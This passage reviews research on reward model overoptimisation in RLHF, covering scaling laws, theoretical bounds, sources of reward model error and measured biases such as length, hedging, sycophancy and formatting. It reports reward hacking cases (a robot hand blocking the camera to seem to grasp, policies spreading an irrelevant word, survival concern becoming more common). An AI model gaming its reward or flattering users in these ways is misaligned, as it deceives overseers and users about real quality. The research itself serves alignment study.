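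"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-weight reward model from the InstructGPT project as its "gold" model and treated that model's scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

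Two simple curves fitted the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at e, or about 2.7, times that distance. If the curves hold that far, the whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning curve is certainly wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

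Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so policies could gain more before their gold scores began to fall. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

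Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL value doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not improve. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

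Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold score has three times the variance of the noise, on average three quarters of any increase in the proxy score is real. Such noise makes gains smaller than they appear, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

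The gold model also limits what the experiment can show. It stands in for the labellers, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Its design is similar to the proxies', and it may share mistakes with them that a person would notice.

Evidence based on human labels supports the same conclusion. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second, according to their graph in Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization*. Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model and not a full description of the goal.

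### Newer experiments

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N random responses is on average about σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one. Choosing it creates a KL divergence of roughly log N, which explains why gains at first grow with the square root of the KL divergence.

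Limited data puts a ceiling on this growth. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and, in this simplified model, reveals nothing about any others. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

A thousand times as much data therefore justifies only about 6.9 more units of KL divergence. The bound explains why gains level off, but it does not by itself predict that quality will fall.

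Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence for the square root, although the square root did fit the larger proxies better. The researchers tested best-of-n and the exponential formula on responses drawn from a fixed model and didn't train any policies, so the experiments don't show how PPO or GRPO would behave.

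Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their generative reward models were language models that read two stories and wrote a verdict on which was better. Some gave only the verdict, and others reasoned first. The gold model, which had 32 billion weights, learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with those votes 79% of the time on stories outside its training data. They trained the policies with online direct preference optimisation, in which the policy repeatedly writes two new stories for a prompt, the reward model picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the reference model.

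The reasoning reward models agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only models did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only models reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. In one experiment, where the reward model and the policy each had 4 billion weights, the policy trained with the verdict-only model peaked at 961. The policy trained with the reasoning reward model reached 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same reasoning reward model had a rating of 542, even though the off-the-shelf version agreed with the gold model on only 60.0% of test pairs, compared with 83.2% for the reasoning reward model.

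These results confirm that a policy can get worse under a more accurate reward model, but they don't show that reasoning is the cause. The two kinds of reward model differed in training method as well as format. The gold model also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the reward models that did so. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in direct preference optimisation when the policy moves far from the reference model.

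### When is an imperfect score safe to optimise?

A low average error on the training data does not guarantee a good policy, according to a theoretical paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They call a set of training data safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy close to the best possible one. Data that covers every possible response is safe if the permitted error is tiny. But the permitted error gets smaller as the rarest response gets rarer, and language has so many possible responses that the requirement becomes impractical. For any fixed error, the data is unsafe if it rarely covers the responses of some bad policy. Similar results hold with a KL penalty.

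Their example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some will barely appear in the training data. If one such style makes up 1 in 100,000 training examples and the reward model overrates it by 5 points, the average error rises by only 0.00005. But if the mistake puts the harmful answer 1 point above a refusal, and the reference model gives it odds of 1 to 100,000, then with β = 0.05 the best policy multiplies those odds by e^20, or about 485 million, making the harmful answer almost certain.

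This worst-case proof shows that such a reward model can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. The policy would also have to produce the cat emoji style by chance before PPO could reinforce it.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the size of the errors affects how well a KL penalty protects against them. They model the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can get an enormous score while staying very close to the reference model.

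For example, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than t points is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them in 1% of responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Producing errors above 100,000 points in 0.01% of responses also raises the average by at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.001. The other responses are no better than before. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, producing errors above 1,000 points in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 10.

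The outcome is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores, but found only text that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best string in 1% of responses would create a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

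This is reassuring about extreme errors in those two models, but the assumption that errors are independent of quality is less plausible. Kwa and colleagues think it probably doesn't hold in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on very long responses, which may also be worse.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a guarantee that doesn't require independence. They consider a score that correlates positively, with coefficient r, with true quality among the reference model's responses. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising that score produces a policy with lower true quality than the reference model. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving, but self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads so that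 motorway traffic could go faster.

For chatbots, their theorem reads

gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) · [gain in score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

with each gain in standard deviations. The χ² divergence is the policy's average of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1, which increases much faster than the KL divergence when a rare response becomes common. If r is 0.9, χ² is 1 and the score rises by 0.8 standard deviations, true quality must rise by at least 0.4.

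The theorem shows why a high correlation by itself is little reassurance about the tic. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the tic doesn't affect it, a bonus of 0.3 on 0.2% of responses leaves the correlation at 0.9999. A policy that differs from the reference model only in using the tic 45% of the time has a KL divergence of 2.1 but a χ² divergence of 99. The two terms in the brackets are then equal, so the guaranteed gain is zero, which is correct because quality hasn't changed.

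The theorem suggests penalising χ² instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference model scored 16.37 on the large model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. They did not train a policy directly on the large reward model for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack that one too with enough optimisation.

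## Where do the errors in a reward model come from?

Developers make a reward model from human judgments, a pretrained network and a collection of responses for people to compare. Each of these can introduce errors, and so can the labels, which record what people chose but not why.

### Hurried judgments

Raters often work quickly and see only part of what matters. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors one or two sentences of instructions for each task. The contractors then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips, averaging three to five seconds per pair. In the Atari game Q*bert, the agent trained on their choices never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips are confusing. In the simulated robot tasks, the usual score includes a penalty for large forces in the joints, but the researchers dropped it because people can't see those forces in a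 video.

A policy can earn approval by exploiting what raters can't see. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about this research describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. A reward model that predicted the raters' judgments perfectly would still reward this behaviour.

Copying may have earned approval in a similar way in the summaries of Ziegler and colleagues, where some labellers treated it as a sign of accuracy. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not ask them to penalise copying. The trained policy learned to skip the irrelevant opening of a text and copy from the rest. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones that people had written, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The researchers warned that testing a model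 with the same labellers who trained it shows only that it fits their judgments, which may not capture what the developers care about.

Lambert writes that raters can also give too much weight to the beginning of a response, and that they tend to favour answers that agree with them. The criteria that developers think to include in their instructions don't cover many of these habits.

### What averaging does to disagreement

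Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on which text was most positive, and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Some disagreement is random and will average out with more data. But people also want different things, and a reward model that gives each response one score has to combine their preferences.

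*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

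The Borda count can contradict a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70%. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people will prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. More labels of the same kind won't fix this, but removing C from the comparisons would.

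The labels also leave out how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are in this group and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores a response that mentions it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points lower than one that doesn't. With β = 0.05, the best policy divides the odds of mentioning the grant by about a trillion.

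The Borda count normally ranks responses in order of average benefit if the variation between raters has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. They also point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so it is sometimes an advantage that the Borda count ignores how strong preferences are. Raters may also be able to get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, a weakness known from voting theory.

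Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed aims using Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained three reward models and used them to score pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful response the higher score, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

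| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data sometimes let helpfulness outweigh harm because its input didn't show which aim a rater had applied. The researchers then trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. A drop like this can alert developers to a conflict between raters' aims that the data doesn't record.

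People disagree about harmless matters too. In Community Alignment, a public collection of comparisons, raters on the whole strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A reward model trained on everyone's labels will favour bullet points for those people as well.

### Labels don't record why a response won

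Suppose that answers with headings and lists win 70% of comparisons against plain ones, but only because better writers tend to use formatting. The formatting itself makes no difference to anyone. If a reward model could detect nothing except formatting, it would have to explain the 70% with a formatting bonus b, so that σ(b) = 0.7. That gives

b = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

The predictions would be perfectly calibrated on comparisons like these, but the whole bonus for headings would be undeserved. Training a policy on this score would teach it to add headings without improving its writing.

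A real reward model can also detect some of the difference in quality, which reduces the bonus. Suppose people choose the better-written answer 80% of the time, and the formatted answer is better written in five out of six pairs. Formatted answers then win 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70% of the time, as before. The table shows the bonus that best fits these choices, depending on how often the reward model can detect which answer is better written.

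| How often the reward model can tell which answer is better written | Bonus for formatting |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0 |

The bonus shrinks slowly because formatting remains a useful clue whenever the reward model is unsure about the writing. Even at 90%, a bonus of 0.48 with β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of formatting by nearly 15,000. Labelled pairs that differed only in formatting would correct the error, since people would choose the formatted response about half the time. But such pairs are rare, because two responses sampled from a language model usually differ in many ways.

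### An experiment with a trait that accompanies quality

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created this kind of confusion in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned an open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" whether or not it was relevant to the question, while its poor answers did not. Then they trained the model with ordinary RLHF, using GPT-4.1 in place of the labellers. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair.

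In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred response contained the word "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. When 20 people judged responses to 1,000 prompts, the figures were similar, at 36% and 1.3%. Given two responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

The reward model learned to favour the word anyway. In a test on pairs of responses with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, with an average lead of 0.61 points. PPO then raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. The very weak KL penalty, with a β of 0.001, probably contributed to this. But direct preference optimisation also reached nearly 100% with a β of 0.1, and best-of-n sampling with 16 responses raised the share from 20% to 60%.

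These figures overstate the effect of the reward model's error alone. This policy's answers with the word were better, so even an accurate reward model would often choose them. Hahm and colleagues confirmed this with four independent reward models. These models preferred responses without the word when the content was similar, but best-of-n sampling with them still made the word more common.

Two other language models, in which the word had no link to quality, give a better measure of the error. Hahm and colleagues trained them with PPO, using reward models built from the same skewed comparisons. The share of responses with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller, but they show that the comparisons can pass the habit to a model that didn't start with it.

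Even a weak link between the trait and quality can make the trait more common. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-n raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. In another test, the researchers mixed skewed pairs into Anthropic's ordinary comparisons. When 5% of the pairs were skewed, best-of-n raised the share by an amount comparable to the increase with the original skewed data. Nine other traits became more common under best-of-n, including promotion of particular brands, claims that one gender is superior, and concern for the model's own survival.

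In "alignment tampering", the policy affects its own reward because people compare responses that the policy wrote. The model does not have to intend this or detect that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues created the link between the word and quality themselves, and they leave open whether a similar link arises in ordinary training.

### What the pretrained network brings with it

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it contains associations from pretraining before it is trained on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these associations in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and the others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a psychology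 dictionary to identify words about "agency", such as "success" and "freedom", and words about "communion", such as "love" and "friends".

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked about the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency, while those for the Llama-based models included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. One developer had trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. The top-ranked words were forms of "Love" for the Gemma version and forms of "Freedom" for the Llama version.

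Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both before and after the models were tuned to follow instructions. They also compared the language models by running the formula for the best policy backwards. If π₁ is the starting model and π₂ the trained one, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

r(y) = β · log(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + a constant.

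They treated Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, and weighted each token's log ratio by its average probability under the two models, so that tokens that neither model was likely to produce did not dominate the ranking. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

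To find out whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models built on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others with that much data. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team had used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

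There is strong evidence that the starting network affects single-word scores, because the controlled runs varied only the starting network. The effect on a chatbot is less clear, since Christian and colleagues did not train any policies on these reward models. An earlier study using the same one-word method found similar patterns in longer answers, but Christian and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

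### What the comparisons contain

Comparisons can teach a reward model about a trait only if the responses differ in it. Movva and colleagues studied which traits vary in seven public collections of these comparisons and which ones predict people's choices. They represented the difference between each pair of responses as a list of numbers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each list down into a few recognisable features. This gave about 32 features per collection, which a language model described in words. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen when length stayed the same.

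How developers generate the responses affects which traits vary between them. Two of the collections, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment. If no pair differs in a trait, the labels contain no direct evidence about it, so whatever the reward model inherited from pretraining can have more influence on how it scores that trait.

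The collections also contradict one another. Jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and on Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, but lowered it in Anthropic's comparisons. Anthropic's raters preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, but on Arena a refusal lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature there. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that many refusals were correct and that the winning response was often unsafe. Developers often combine such collections, and a reward model trained on the mixture can't distinguish one group's labels from another's.

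Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the Arena comparisons in which this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 labels raised its score to 46.2% and left its performance on other subjects about the same. Only the labels changed, so the original votes must have caused much of the problem.

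Some associations come from the choice of prompts. In Community Alignment, raters were 34 points less likely to prefer responses that stressed sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The raters probably weren't hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

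The regression finds correlations and can't establish that a feature caused people's choices. This matters less here than it would in a study of human psychology, because a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. The features also miss part of what matters to raters. In predicting choices, they improved on guessing by 67% as much as a full reward model did. The analysis also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

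### When the policy moves away from the comparisons

Even good comparisons can become outdated as training makes the policy's responses less like the ones that people compared.

When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training in the video game Pong, the reward model learned just part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

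Ziegler and colleagues measured the effect on language models by comparing two versions of their method. In one, the reward model learned only from comparisons of the original model's responses. In the other, they kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. When the task was to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time, and the policy trained without them often wrote inaccurate summaries. On simpler tasks about writing style, the two versions did equally well, perhaps because those tasks need very little data.

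Lambert advises developers to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training, or from a close relative, because each model has its own patterns of writing. Meta did this for Llama 2, collecting preference data in 14 stages. Lambert says the need for such data is not well documented, but it is consistent with the failures Malik and colleagues saw when a reward model and a policy came from different base models.

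Fresh comparisons can also weaken a habit the policy has already learned, but slowly. Hahm and colleagues repeated their experiment for five rounds. In each new round, they added comparisons of responses from the best policy so far, retrained the reward model and restarted training from the original policy. The word "AI" still spread rapidly in the second and third rounds. By then it appeared in nearly every response, so most new pairs contained it on both sides and did not train the reward model to favour it further. In the fifth round the word spread much less, but the quality of the responses also improved more slowly.

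## Which biases do current reward models show, and do trained models copy them?

Reward models at the top of public benchmarks still raise or lower their scores for length, confident wording, agreement with the user and other features that don't make an answer correct. Researchers have been slower to examine policies for the same biases. One set of experiments shows that policies copy a reward model's preference for bold type and lists, and there is good evidence that they copy a preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several other biases in five reward models but did not examine whether policies pick them up in training.

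### Five reward models and one set of tests

Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The one built on an 8-billion-weight Llama model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper appeared. The other two were trained the same way but start from Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion weights. The fourth, also built on Llama, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model from 2023, built on the DeBERTa network.

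Most of the tests use questions with known answers from collections of school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems. Fein and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt or response that did not affect the answer's correctness, then checked whether the reward model still gave the right answer the higher score. The table gives their main results, with RewardBench 2 accuracy for comparison.

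| | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | Ai2, Llama 8B | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 accuracy | 89.4% | 85.4% | 69.8% | 79.8% | 26.4% |
| Picks a short right answer over a wrong one | 75.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 49.5% |
| Picks a padded right answer over a wrong one | 67.7% | 71.0% | 67.5% | 56.2% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | 27.1 points | 23.1 points | 30.6 points | 22.6 points | 9.4 points |
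| Accuracy gap between first and last position (mathematics) | 7.5 to 24.3 points across the two 8B Skywork models | see left | 4.4 points | 18.2 points | 37.2 points |
| Agrees with a user's wrong suggestion | 30.8% | 23.7% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| Average correlation with a model's style | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In the position row, the gap is 24.3 points for Skywork's Llama model and 7.5 points for its 8-billion-weight Qwen model.

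These tests compare scores with the correct answers rather than with people's choices, so they can't show whether an error came from the reward model or from the labels it was trained on. Either kind of error can lead the reward model to score a policy's outputs too highly.

### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model attempt each school mathematics problem 100 times, then took one right and one wrong solution to each. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote the right solutions with more explanation, which raised their average to 477 words.

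The OpenAssistant model is biased towards long answers. It could not tell short right answers from wrong ones, but it chose the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was padded to be much longer. The four newer models showed the opposite bias, and their accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 25 points when the right answer was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to efforts by the models' developers to remove the preference for long answers from the training data, which seem to have gone too far. Part of the drop could be justified if the padding introduced mistakes. The small model that did the padding was told to keep the answer, but it may have made errors when expanding a calculation.

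Other measurements suggest that the newer models penalise length less. On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. These correlations mix different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is a better guide. Fein and colleagues measured this with 64 responses per prompt. On general instructions, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.17. On mathematics, it was 0.30 for the OpenAssistant model and within 0.03 of zero for the other four. The newer models therefore penalise heavy artificial padding, but their scores hardly vary with the ordinary differences in length among a policy's responses, at least in mathematics.

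### Hedging and stated confidence

To test hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer.

All five reward models departed from this order. On average, they ranked the right answer above an unhedged wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer was hedged. The effect was strongest in mathematics, where the leading Skywork model scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both responses gave the same wrong answer, it scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of cases. There were exceptions, such as the Ai2 model, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer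 higher 63% of the time on one set of general knowledge questions.

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had done this by adding confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses. Some reward models favoured particular numbers, so Fein and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead. For each question, they recorded which label scored highest and whether the reward model could pick the right answer without labels. If the scores reflected the reward model's ability to answer, "high" would score highest mainly on questions it got right. The rank correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the leading Skywork model, 0.27 for the Ai2 model and 0.18 or less for the others. Training on such scores would do little to reward a policy for stating its confidence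 accurately.

### Answer order and agreement with the user

The order in which a question lists its options also affects how well reward models perform. In one version of this test, researchers ended the question with a list such as "The answer is either Paris, Rome, Madrid or Berlin" and moved the correct option from first place to last. The OpenAssistant model did better when the correct option came last, while the other four tended to do better when it came first. The gap depended heavily on the subject. For the leading Skywork model, it was 24.3 points in mathematics but less than 2 points on a broad test of academic knowledge.

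The agreement test added a line such as "I think the answer is Rome" to the user's question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models switched to it in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate again varied by subject, with the Ai2 model switching 76% of the time in mathematics and 27% on one set of general knowledge questions.

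The bias towards agreeing with users is harder to remove because agreement is useful when the user is right. The Ai2 model agreed with right suggestions 99.6% of the time, compared with 58% for wrong ones. The OpenAssistant model agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often, at 60% and 63%. A simple repair that reduced the length and hedging biases could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement.

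The three Skywork models share a training procedure but differ in how often they follow wrong suggestions and in how much answer order affects them. These differences fit the evidence from Christian and colleagues that a reward model keeps some traits of the network it started from, although the Skywork models also differ in size.

### Resemblance to a particular model's style

The last of these biases depends on which model's writing a response resembles. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each was under ten models, adjusting for length. They then subtracted the median score of the other nine models from each model's score. A high result for Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, means that the response is more typical of that model than of the other nine.

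The absolute correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1, but some pairings were much stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Squaring the highest correlation suggests that this resemblance accounts for about 14% of the variation in that reward model's score rankings.

The leading Skywork reward model is built on Llama 3.1, but its scores correlated more strongly with resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B (0.25) than with resemblance to Llama 3.1 (0.19), so reward models don't simply favour answers that resemble the model they are built on. The correlations also don't show whether style itself raises the scores. If Qwen2.5-7B tends to assign high probability to well-written answers, a reward model that gave good writing high scores would produce the same pattern.

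### Bold type, lists and emoji

Formatting is easier to isolate, because it can often be removed without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses from seven language models and made a copy of each with one kind of formatting removed. They built 200 pairs for each kind and measured how often different judges preferred the formatted version. A tie counted as half a win, so a judge indifferent to formatting would score 50%.

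| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to compare responses | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic, which writes a verdict | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

Nearly all of these judges prefer bold type, but they differ on emoji. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. Some preference for lists may be reasonable, since removing list markers can make a response harder to read.

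Bold type is also more common in the responses that human voters prefer, but the difference is smaller. In about 50,000 votes from Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold type, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. When GPT-4 judged responses on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These comparisons don't control for content, so part of the difference may be because better answers happened to use bold type more often.

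### How much of RLHF was just longer answers?

A policy may share a bias with its reward model without having learned it from the reward model. It may have picked up the bias from example responses, or the bias may tend to occur in better answers. The clearest test is to change the bias in the reward model, keep everything else the same, and see whether the trained policy changes too.

Length was the first bias studied this way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion weights on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has questions with answers that people compared, Stack has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues for which a language model deliberately wrote one better and one worse response.

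One study separated length from other improvements by sorting responses into groups spanning 20 tokens and comparing the average reward before and after training within each group. Suppose short responses score 1.0 and long ones 2.0, and training raises both scores by 0.1. If training also raises the share of long responses from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7-point gain, or about 14%, comes from improvements other than length.

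| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
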